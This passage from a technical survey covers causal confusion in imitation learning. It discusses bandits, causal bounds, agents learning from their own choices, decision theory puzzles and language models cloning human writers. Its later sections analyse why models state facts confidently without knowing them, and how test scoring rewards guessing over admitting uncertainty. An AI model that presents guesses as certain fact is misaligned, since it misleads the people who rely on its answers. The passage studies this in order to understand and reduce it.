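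The boundary is sharp because the two kinds of evidence compete in the conditional posterior. In the original five-armed bandit, where the demonstrator pulls a wrong arm in 40 per cent of rounds, a mistaken belief can sustain itself if more than about 14 per cent of the payouts are misleading. If the demonstrator errs in only 20 per cent of rounds, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent.

Both agents in these simulations knew the rules and calculated their posteriors, so Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to control two simulated robots. Each robot had to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator knew from the start. One imitator could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the other found out the target speed after 200 steps. The researchers gave cloning and DAgger the same 25 recordings and the same amount of training, and ran each method four times.

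Clones that saw the last five steps earned less than clones that saw only the current one. With DAgger, the longer history did not cause this drop, and imitators that saw it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately than those that didn't.

DAgger queries the demonstrator, so the robot experiments do not show that practice alone would work as well. The evidence on practice alone is mixed. GAIL, which practices without querying the demonstrator, beat an ordinary clone in only one of the three control tasks that Vuorio and colleagues used.

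Swamy and colleagues describe interaction with the environment as sufficient to prevent latching. They also call it necessary, which is too strong as a general claim because Vuorio and colleagues proved that endless recordings can identify the interventional policy if every combination of situation and action keeps recurring. But real recordings of a competent demonstrator are finite and seldom include many bad actions.

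### Using biased records to guide trials

An imitator that receives rewards can look for the best action by trial and error or retrain on its own successes, so it does not have to match a demonstrator. Biased records can still reduce the number of trials it needs.

Bareinboim and colleagues demonstrate this with their clinic, whose records omit patients' ages. In one version, treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent of all patients and treatment 1 would cure 10 per cent. The physicians again give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth, whom it cannot help.

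| | Recovery rate in the records | Recovery rate if everyone received it | Natural bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The recorded rates favour the wrong treatment, and the bounds overlap, so the records cannot show which treatment is better. Suppose an agent that does not see patients' ages now begins to treat patients itself. Its own choices are normally free of confounding, so it can learn from their results. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each treatment an optimistic estimate,

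average result so far + √(2 log t / N)

where t is the number of the current round and N is how often the agent has tried the treatment. The agent chooses the treatment with the higher estimate. A rarely tried treatment has a large bonus, so the agent keeps returning to treatment 1 to make sure that its poor results were not just bad luck.

The improved method keeps each estimate within the natural bounds. The records cap the estimate for treatment 1 at 0.3, while the estimate for treatment 0 almost always stays above its true rate of 0.4. The agent therefore settles on treatment 0 almost immediately, and its own trials show that this treatment does better than 0.3.

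Bareinboim and colleagues measure the saving as regret, the expected number of recoveries lost by not always giving the better treatment. If the recovery rates differ by Δ, the regret of ordinary UCB with two treatments after T patients is at most

8 log(T) / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ

When the ceiling for the worse treatment is below the true rate of the better one, the first term disappears. With a Δ of 0.3 and 10,000 patients, the guaranteed maximum falls from about 247 lost recoveries to 1.3. When the ceiling is above that true rate, the guarantee is the same as for ordinary UCB.

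Simulations with 5,000 recorded patients followed the same pattern. With a Δ of 0.3, the agent that used the bounds settled on treatment 0 almost at once and clearly outperformed ordinary UCB. When treatment 1 would cure 30 per cent of patients instead of 10, its upper bound was 0.5 and the two agents did about equally well.

A third agent counted the recorded patients as if it had treated them itself, and did worst. In the version where treatment 1 cures 30 per cent, it still rated that treatment higher for most of the 10,000 rounds. About 1,000 of the recorded patients received treatment 0, and none of them recovered. At a cure rate of 40 per cent, the agent would have to give treatment 0 to another 3,000 patients to bring that treatment's average up to 30 per cent.

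Natural bounds alone can never prove that one action is better than another. They can limit an agent's optimism, but ruling out an action before the first trial requires stronger assumptions. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (Gong, You and Zhang, 2023) lets engineers add constraints, such as the known frequency of a gene in the population or a limit on the strength of the confounding. In the earlier two-action example, an agent that accepts a confounding limit of Λ = 2 can discard action 0 without trying it.

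A wrong bound can permanently exclude the best action, so Gong and colleagues also provide a safer version for bounds estimated from limited data. *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data* (2023) computes bounds from records that also over-represent some kinds of cases. It guarantees that the agent does no worse than a conventional bandit algorithm, even if the bounds are loose.

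An agent can also use records to correct for unlucky trials. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, describe a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60 per cent of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. The demonstrator sees the light and presses A in 90 per cent of red cases and 40 per cent of green ones. The agent is colour-blind, and its records show only which button the demonstrator pressed and whether the door opened.

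The natural bounds on the chance of opening the door are 0.54 to 0.84 for A and 0.24 to 0.94 for B. Suppose the agent presses each button ten times and the door opens five times for each. On these trials alone, the buttons seem equally good. But the agent knows from the records that A's rate is at least 0.54, so it raises its estimate for A and correctly prefers it. Such bad luck is common, since a button that works 60 per cent of the time will open the door five times or fewer in 37 per cent of sets of ten presses.

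In their experiments, Gasse and colleagues fitted a single model with a hidden variable to both the records and the agent's own trials, without calculating bounds explicitly. The model assumes that the environment works the same way in both, but that only the demonstrator's choices can depend on the hidden variable. With 512 recorded samples, an agent using this model learned faster than one that ignored the records and one that treated them as its own trials. The result held for both the door problem and a longer one with 50 steps. The model also did at least as well as the alternatives when the demonstrator was always right, was always wrong or acted at random.

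Bounds reduce regret less in the long run when a task involves several decisions. Wang, Yang and Wang point out in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) that an earlier method based on bounds has the same regret as learning without records once the number of trials is very large. Their method multiplies the regret by a factor that falls towards zero as the records become more informative. But it requires records that permit back-door or front-door adjustment, so the effects must already be identifiable.

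### Copying a demonstrator that experiments

The demonstrators discussed so far already knew the hidden fact, so their records contain few examples of anyone finding it out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied demonstrators who don't know the fact at first and experiment to find it.

Their formal argument concerns systems of n variables whose causal links vary from one system to the next. In every recording, the demonstrator sets each variable in turn and observes what changes. It then receives a goal and uses what it has learned to reach it:

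do(X₁), do(X₂), …, do(Xₙ), then the best actions for the goal

An imitator can copy the first phase in a new system because the routine is always the same. If the effects of the variables simply add up, this gives the imitator the information it needs to work out the causal links. If the variables interact, it would have to set several of them at once. The imitator can in principle choose well in the second phase, but the argument does not guarantee that a trained network will draw the right conclusions from results it has never seen before.

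Lampinen and colleagues tested this on systems of five variables, A to E. Each episode had new causal links, link strengths and noise levels. The demonstrator first experimented for five steps, setting one variable to 4 or −4 at each step. It was then given a variable to maximise, and took the best action for that goal. A transformer learned to predict the demonstrator's actions through ordinary behavioural cloning and never acted during training.

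The researchers made sure that D did not influence E, directly or indirectly, in any of the 1,277 causal structures used for training, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E came through D. An imitator that had only memorised which variables affect E during training would not have chosen D.

The imitator earned close to the maximum reward in these systems, and its choices matched the best actions significantly more often than the choices of four simpler strategies did. One strategy repeated the experiment that had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another chose the experiment that had changed that variable most, reversing the direction if necessary. The other two relied on correlations. The imitator had therefore learned to use experimental results in a way that also worked for a link missing from its training.

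This ability depended on the variety of the training data. With 428 causal structures instead of 1,277, the imitator did less well on the new link, and with 195 it did poorly. The method was more robust to changes in how the variables combined. Imitators trained only on linear systems still earned more than 75 per cent of the maximum reward in nonlinear ones.

In another test with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the demonstrator experimented only on those. The imitator learned to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen. All these systems were small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in more realistic ones.

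### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem concerns records of a system that nobody has intervened on, but recordings of a demonstrator acting consist of interventions and their results. Lampinen and colleagues compare the imitator to someone reading a scientific paper. The paper's data are experimental even though the reader did not run the experiments.

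The demonstrator also had no private knowledge of the causal links. It experimented in a fixed order from a random starting point, then acted on the results, which the recordings include. Given the same history, it would have acted the same way whatever the true links were, so the factor P(a | θ) that causes self-delusion cancels. A demonstrator that knew the links from the start could have taken the best action without experimenting. A clone of that demonstrator would have had to guess, like the imitators in the Corners task.

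The imitator learns a procedure from the recordings, but they don't show the effects in a new system. It learns that D affects E in a test system by setting D and seeing E change, so it must be able to intervene after training.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by removing the experiments from both training and testing. In one version, the imitator went straight to the goal, and in another it watched the variables change on their own before choosing. The second version did better than the first, but both did much worse than the original, even on causal structures of the kind used in training.

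An agent trained on recordings of experiments does not always learn to experiment well. In a 2022 study by Kosoy and colleagues, which Lampinen and colleagues cite, behavioural cloning performed poorly on another causal learning task. A Decision Transformer did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore.

### Learning from explanations

Lampinen and colleagues also tested imitators in a harder environment, where the agent saw only images. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these respects, but it was not told which respect mattered. In the first few rounds, it could change an object's features and see whether picking a unique object earned a reward, but in the last round it could only choose an object.

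Imitators learned this task much better when they also had to predict short explanations of the results, for example that a choice was right because the object had a unique shape. They could then handle new combinations of features and starting arrangements harder than any in training.

In another experiment, the rewarded object in every recording was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the actions and rewards fitted three different rules equally well. Imitators that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations therefore worked like an added assumption, and a wrong explanation would have influenced the imitators' choices just as much.

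The researchers then described the task in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example games in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two, but in the test it was the third. Chinchilla could choose its own experiments and usually drew the right conclusion from them, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

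The examples also had to show enough experimenting. In the standard version, the demonstrator always tried colour, then shape, then texture. When the demonstrator instead stopped as soon as it found the rewarded feature, Chinchilla did much worse on games where texture was the rewarded feature, because the demonstrator never tried texture in the examples.

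## Whether an agent's own choice is an intervention

An agent that learns from its own actions can still be misled if something hidden influences both its choices and the outcomes. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning actions at random, but when an agent chooses for its own reasons, those reasons may depend on something it hasn't noticed.

### Knowing why one acted

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience normally avoids this problem. Its policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so the agent observes every cause of its actions except chance. These causes include any that also affect a later reward. When the agent has observed all such common causes, observing an action and setting it give the same prediction.

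They illustrate this with a soccer player and a coach. The player is close to the goal, and shoots if healthy and holds back if injured. A shot scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is injured. The player and the goalkeeper are each independently healthy with probability 1/2.

A healthy player close to the goal scores with probability 1/2, whether the player chose to shoot or was told to. An injured player always misses. The coach sees where players stand but not whether they are injured. In the coach's records, half of the shots from close range score, because only healthy players chose to take them. If the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will score, because half of the players will be injured. If a player who held back had shot instead, the shot would certainly have missed, since only injured players hold back.

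Schulte and Poupart compare four settings, which differ in whose actions produced the data:

| Source of the learner's data | Does observing an action predict the effect of taking it? |
|---|---|
| The learner's current policy | Yes |
| The learner's earlier policies, stored and reused | Yes |
| Another agent that observed the same things | Yes |
| Another agent that observed more | Not in general |

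Even an agent that learns only from its own experience needs a causal model to answer, in hindsight, what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes the ball, and the team scores a moment later. The player learns from the goal that the goalkeeper is injured, so shooting instead of passing would certainly have scored. The player could not work this out from its past success rate of 1/2.

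The argument also depends on the agent learning from everything that influenced its actions. If a self-driving car brakes partly because of a radar signal but stores only its camera images, its own log will be confounded, much like the drone footage without the tail light.

### The casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes gamblers who do not know why they choose as they do. A casino has two slot machines with lights that blink half the time, and its gamblers are equally likely to be drunk or sober. Sober gamblers tend to choose machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they blink, and drunk gamblers tend to do the opposite. The casino has studied this pattern and built machines that detect drunkenness and adjust their payouts. The table shows the chance of winning, with an asterisk for the machine that gamblers choose when left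 to themselves.

| | Sober, lights off | Sober, lights blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, lights blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of 30 per cent. Inspectors check this with a randomised trial, in which they pay gamblers to play a machine picked by chance. Both machines pay out 30 per cent of the time in the trial, so the casino passes. But gamblers who follow their own inclinations win only 15 per cent of the time.

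Standard bandit algorithms do no better here than choosing at random. They ignore the gambler's inclination, so their choices are unrelated to drink or lights and their results are unconfounded. They correctly learn that each machine pays out 30 per cent on average, which gives them no reason to prefer either. They go wrong by not using the inclination as evidence about the hidden circumstances.

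Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl therefore propose that an agent should pause before acting, note which action it is about to take, and treat that intention as evidence. If x is the intended action, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[Y_a | X = x]

where Y_a is the result that playing a would have. They call this rule the regret decision criterion.

The gamblers' records supply the value of following an inclination, which is 0.15. With two machines, the value of going against it follows from combining those records with the trial. Gamblers are equally likely to favour either machine, so for machine 1,

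0.30 = 1/2 × 0.15 + 1/2 × E[Y_1 | X = 2]

The unknown value is 0.45, and the calculation for machine 2 gives the same figure. A gambler who always played the machine they had not intended to play would win three times as often as before. With more than two machines, this calculation no longer gives a single answer, but the agent can instead experiment separately within each group of rounds in which it had the same intention.

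Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each and counted how many expected wins each method lost compared with a player who knew about the drink and the lights. Ordinary Thompson sampling lost about 150. A version that used the intended action as an input lost 11, and one that also started with the gamblers' records lost about 1.

In a second simulation, they changed the payouts so that machine 1 paid out more often in the gamblers' records, by 40 per cent to 15, while machine 2 paid out slightly more often in a randomised trial, by 37.5 per cent to 35. Gamblers inclined towards machine 1 do better to play machine 2, which raises their chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, and those inclined towards machine 2 do better to play machine 1, which raises theirs from 15 to 30.

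The best plan in both simulations is to go against every inclination, but only because of how the payouts were set. If an inclination reflected useful knowledge, such as a doctor's sound instinct about a patient, an agent using the same rule would follow it. Bareinboim and colleagues have since extended the rule to a wider class of policies that take the agent's intended action into account.

Schulte and Poupart reply that people may not know what causes their intentions, but that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs, and therefore the causes of its outputs. So a program that learns from its own experience is unlikely to be in the gambler's position. This argument is convincing for programs whose inputs engineers control and record, but less convincing for people. The athlete, for example, might hold back because of an injury that has not yet caused any pain.

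### The smoking lesion

Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of which probabilities an agent should use when choosing. Decision theory ranks options by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, while causal decision theory uses a probability that reflects only what the act would bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this distinction in 1978. They described evidential expected utility as an act's value as news, and causal expected utility as its efficacy in achieving the agent's goals.

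The standard illustration imagines that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose half of all people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 50 per cent get cancer. Of those who don't, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Then

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

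P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | do(abstain)) = 0.30

An evidential theorist who relied on these figures would give up smoking unless the pleasure outweighed 24 percentage points of cancer risk. A causal theorist who enjoys smoking would smoke, because abstaining does not remove the lesion.

Evidential theorists have a reply, which Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, traces to Ellery Eells and Huw Price. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an inclination to smoke, which they can notice before deciding. Suppose that everyone with the lesion, and nobody else, feels a craving, and that the lesion affects smoking only through this craving. Then people with the craving have a 50 per cent risk of cancer whether or not they smoke, and people without it have a 10 per cent risk either way. Choosing to smoke provides no further evidence about cancer, so both theories recommend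 smoking to anyone who enjoys it.

Like Schulte and Poupart's argument, this reply depends on the agent having observed what influenced its choice. It fails if the lesion also influences the choice in a way the person cannot notice, because smoking would then still be evidence of the lesion, even for someone who had taken the craving into account.

### Newcomb's problem

The two theories still disagree about a problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both.

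| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Evidential theorists therefore take one box, and with these payoffs would do so at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent. Causal theorists point out that the choice cannot alter what is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever the probability that the opaque box contains the money.

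People who take one box usually end up richer, which is the main argument for doing so. Causal theorists answer that the situation rewards irrationality. Some add that before the predictor examines you, it would be rational to become the kind of person who takes one box, even though taking both is rational once the boxes are in place.

If the predictor relied only on the agent's inclination, an agent that notices this inclination gets no further evidence about the prediction from its choice. But as Stern points out, the predictor might also foresee whether the agent will act on the inclination. The choice then remains evidence about the prediction, however well the agent knows its own mind.

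### Choosing as do(a)

Meek and Glymour (1994) argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of this debate is misplaced. They say both sides can use the same formula for expected utility, but differ over whether to condition on the act or on an intervention that brings it about. If the agent regards its choice as do(both boxes), it deletes the arrow from its disposition to the act. The choice then provides no evidence about the prediction, and taking both boxes has the higher expected utility.

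Stern notes a difficulty for this view. Someone facing Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor is usually right and has no reason to believe they are an exception, so they have no reason to think they are intervening. A defender can reply that only interventions are genuine choices, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that a suitable intervention may not exist. An intervention in the technical sense requires some influence on the act that is independent of its other causes. There is no such influence if earlier causes completely determine the agent's choice and the predictor sometimes errs because it has imperfect information about them. Schwarz observes that robots could easily be in this situation and would still have decisions to make. Even if an independent influence exists, it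 may be something like random electrical activity in the muscles, which the agent does not control.

Conditioning on an intervention can also bring back the spurious evidence it was supposed to remove. In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, the agent's free decision to smoke and its getting cancer each have a probability of 0.9. Under the other, each has a probability of 0.1. Both hypotheses treat the decision and the cancer as independent. But deciding to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so

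P(cancer | free decision to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By the same reasoning, the probability after a free decision to abstain is 0.18, although neither decision has any effect on cancer.

A formula from David Lewis, closely related to one from Brian Skyrms, avoids this error:

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) U(K, a)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend on the agent's acts, and U(K, a) is the expected value of act a if K is true. The weights P(K) are the agent's beliefs before it acts, so the act cannot count as evidence for one hypothesis over another. In the example, the probability of cancer is 0.5 for both decisions. Back-door adjustment has the same form, with the confounder in place of K. Schwarz concludes that weighting hypotheses by P(K) makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that treats "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty"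 as the two values of K will take both boxes without assuming that its choice is an intervention.

Stern tries to rescue the interventionist view by assuming that all the options have equal objective chances just before a genuine choice. The free decision to smoke would then have the same probability under both of Schwarz's hypotheses, so making it would not be evidence for either. Stern finds the assumption attractive because it would solve several problems at once, but does not claim to have shown it is true.

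Another of those problems arises when the agent already knows something about the effects of its choice. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Underweight babies have better prospects if their mothers smoked, because otherwise the low weight is often caused by a dangerous genetic condition. Given the oracle's news, even a free decision to smoke is evidence that the baby does not have the condition, but smoking cannot prevent it. Birthweight is a collider, so learning it opens the path between smoking and the genetic condition.

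In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject both causal and evidential decision theory and propose that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that has modelled the procedure would have predicted its output, so the agent takes one box. But in the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure, so the agent smokes.

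In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) approach the question statistically. They start with models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, and ask what further assumptions, especially about symmetry, would justify treating actions as interventions.

### Past actions as evidence

An agent that makes several decisions also has to interpret the choices it has already made. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend the two theories to agents that alternate between acting and observing. They find two natural extensions of evidential decision theory. The agent can condition on its next action alone, or on its whole plan for the future. Causal decision theory has only one extension, which uses the probability

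P(next observation | history, do(next action))

The history includes the agent's past actions without the do operator. In the smoking example, a causal agent that has not noticed any craving gives the lesion a probability of 0.5 while deciding whether to smoke. Once it has smoked, it raises this probability to 0.8. Under the interventional policy of Ortega and colleagues, the probability would stay at 0.5.

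The two approaches suit different situations. If the lesion influenced the agent's choice to smoke, then having smoked is evidence of the lesion, and the agent would be wrong to ignore it. In the five-armed bandit, the imitator's first pull is no evidence about which arm is best, and an agent with a correct model of its own behaviour could include that pull in its history without self-delusion.

### How people regard their own choices

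Psychologists have tested whether people reason about their choices as causal theorists recommend. Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) report four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of a situation rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss exceptions, including self-deception.

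Their experiments concern how people think about their choices, not what causes those choices. A gambler in the casino who believed the choice of machine was free of outside influence would still win only 15 per cent of the time.

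## Language models trained on what people wrote

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. To write, it picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again. This is behavioural cloning on a large scale, with writers as the demonstrators and their words as the recorded actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that writers act on knowledge, intentions and moods that the text leaves out, and that a developer may not know what these are.

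Factual statements have the same structure as the box game. A writer who says when a village church was built has usually looked it up. The true year is a confounder because it affects both what the writer says and whether the statement is correct. In the training text, a confidently stated year is usually right. If a model that never learned the year writes the same kind of sentence, the year it states doesn't depend on the true one, so the sentence is usually wrong.

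Suppose the model can narrow the date to 20 equally likely years, and 2 per cent of writers who discuss such a church say they don't know its age. The best prediction of what a writer would say then gives "I don't know" a probability of 2 per cent and each year 4.9 per cent. A model that samples from this prediction will name a year 98 per cent of the time, and only one in 20 of those years will be right. But its sentences will sound as certain as those of people who had looked up the answer.

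Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described this problem early on. Let h be what the human knew and x what the human wrote. A clone that cannot see h learns

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from P(x) gives the same results as guessing a value of h and then writing as if one had observed it. Gao worries most that readers can't tell from the output that information was missing. The model also generates questions only as often as the better-informed human asked them. If the model has more information than the human, it instead gathers facts it doesn't need and then ignores them. Gao adds that the two can differ in ability even when they have the same information. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will still use a calculator as rarely as they do.

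### The model's own words as evidence

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the next step with an imagined conversation. An assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and the customer replies that the menu has tacos instead. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers again.

Some invented numbers show how self-delusion could cause this. Suppose 60 per cent of restaurants serve cheeseburgers and the rest serve tacos. In the training text, staff who can see the menu name the right dish 95 per cent of the time, and customers name it 90 per cent of the time. The model, which cannot see the menu, outputs "cheeseburgers", and the customer says "tacos".

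| | Probability of cheeseburgers if a member of staff had answered | Probability of cheeseburgers when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 60% | 60% |
| After the answer "cheeseburgers" | 97% | 60% |
| After the customer says "tacos" | 76% | 14% |

A model that treats its own answer as if staff had written it will use the middle column and still favour cheeseburgers after the correction. The right-hand column follows the interventional policy, which does not count the model's own words as evidence.

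In a conversation, the same word can come from the user, as an observation, or from the model, as an action. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a network would have to learn what each token means in both roles. With two possible tokens, a history of three tokens would have 64 versions instead of 8. They also warn that if developers added a model's output to the text for later training, the next round would reinforce the model's mistakes. The error is small if the conversation reveals the hidden fact, as when the customer has pasted in the menu.

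### Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

Developers usually fine-tune a language model after training it on general text, which means training it further on a smaller collection, such as questions with human-written answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that this can teach a model to make things up. His example, as reported by The Decoder, was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model already associates the film with the title *Solo*, training on the correct answer teaches it to give an answer it has already learned, but otherwise the training teaches it to produce a title anyway.

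Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument and stressed that the people who write the answers cannot avoid the problem, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. Memorising one unfamiliar answer does little harm unless the model generalises and learns to give specific answers whether or not it has grounds for them. Goldberg expected the same problem in models trained to imitate another model's answers, since the two will have learned different facts. The imitating model may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

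Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. They asked the model PaLM 2-S about each fact many times, using ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if its top answer was right with every prompt. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of facts and tested them on other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, both when accuracy on separate check questions peaked and after 50 passes through the training data.

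| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, at the peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| Highly known only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so they did little damage if training stopped early. The damage then grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relationship as

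accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

where both shares are fractions of the whole fine-tuning set. This line accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The same pattern appeared, less strongly, on kinds of question that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

These results fit Schulman's prediction that unfamiliar answers are harmful, but they don't establish his explanation. The most striking loss, from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent, was on facts the model knew before fine-tuning. A habit of answering without knowledge would explain why a model invents answers, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model would start getting those facts wrong.

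Later studies differ on the mechanism. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses given for unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data, which supports the idea of a learned habit. Sun and colleagues found instead that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which suggests that new facts interfere with old ones.

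Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught models invented facts about places, some with realistic names and others with random strings of characters for names. If fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should do the same harm. But the realistic names made the models forget facts about real places, while the random strings caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. That result also counts against the idea that the models were running out of storage.

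Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of known facts by keeping the model's predictions close to those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. Accuracy on those facts then fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned the new facts. Updating only the network's attention layers, which control how information moves between tokens, also preserved the old facts but prevented the model from learning new ones.

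The experiment is strong evidence that interference causes the forgetting. It is weaker evidence about Schulman's original concern, because Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before. A test of that concern would use questions the model could never answer, allow it to say "I don't know", and measure how often it did so before and after fine-tuning.

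### Whether scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that models guess because training and testing procedures reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that names a year for the church therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while one that says "I don't know" scores none.

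Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If c is 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. A guess about the church would lose 2.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the established tests that developers compete on are scored. They think adding separate tests for hallucination would not be enough.

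They attribute only some false statements to scoring, and also argue that a model will make errors after its initial training on text if it cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. This is compatible with Gao's argument, since in both accounts the model reproduces the form of true statements without the knowledge they were based on. The accounts differ over why the guessing continues after further training. Feedback on the model's own answers should reduce guessing if imitation is responsible, but if scoring is responsible, feedback that gives no credit for admitting ignorance would sustain it or make it worse.

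An experiment could separate the explanations by training copies of one model in the same way except for how their answers are scored. It would have to measure how often each copy guesses when it does not know the answer, rather than how often it is wrong overall. A model that knew 90 per cent of the answers and guessed wrongly at all the others would give 10 wrong answers per 100 questions. One that knew 20 per cent, guessed wrongly at a quarter of the others and admitted ignorance about the rest would give 20, although it guessed at a much smaller share of the questions it could not answer.

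### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

In 2026, many researchers studied a training method that deliberately gives the demonstrator privileged information. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, count more than two hundred works on it. In on-policy self-distillation, one language model plays both the demonstrator, called the teacher, and the imitator, called the student. A training step on a mathematics problem goes as follows:

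1. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model, sees the problem and a correct solution. It writes nothing, but gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's attempt.
3. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Like DAgger, this method trains the student on situations it produced itself, which counters drift. In the standard version, the student's earlier tokens carry no information about the hidden solution beyond what the problem reveals, so the method avoids self-delusion much as counterfactual teaching does. But the student still cannot see the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the student can at best match the teacher's average over the possible solutions.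 Imitators learned the same kind of average in the door game and the corridor.

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) uses a simple game to show how little this average may contain. An answer consists of T tokens, each 0 or 1, and is correct only if all the tokens match. The student chooses each token by tossing a fair coin. Two of the 2^T possible answers are correct, so the student succeeds with probability 2/2^T = 2^(1−T). With ten tokens, it succeeds one time in 512.

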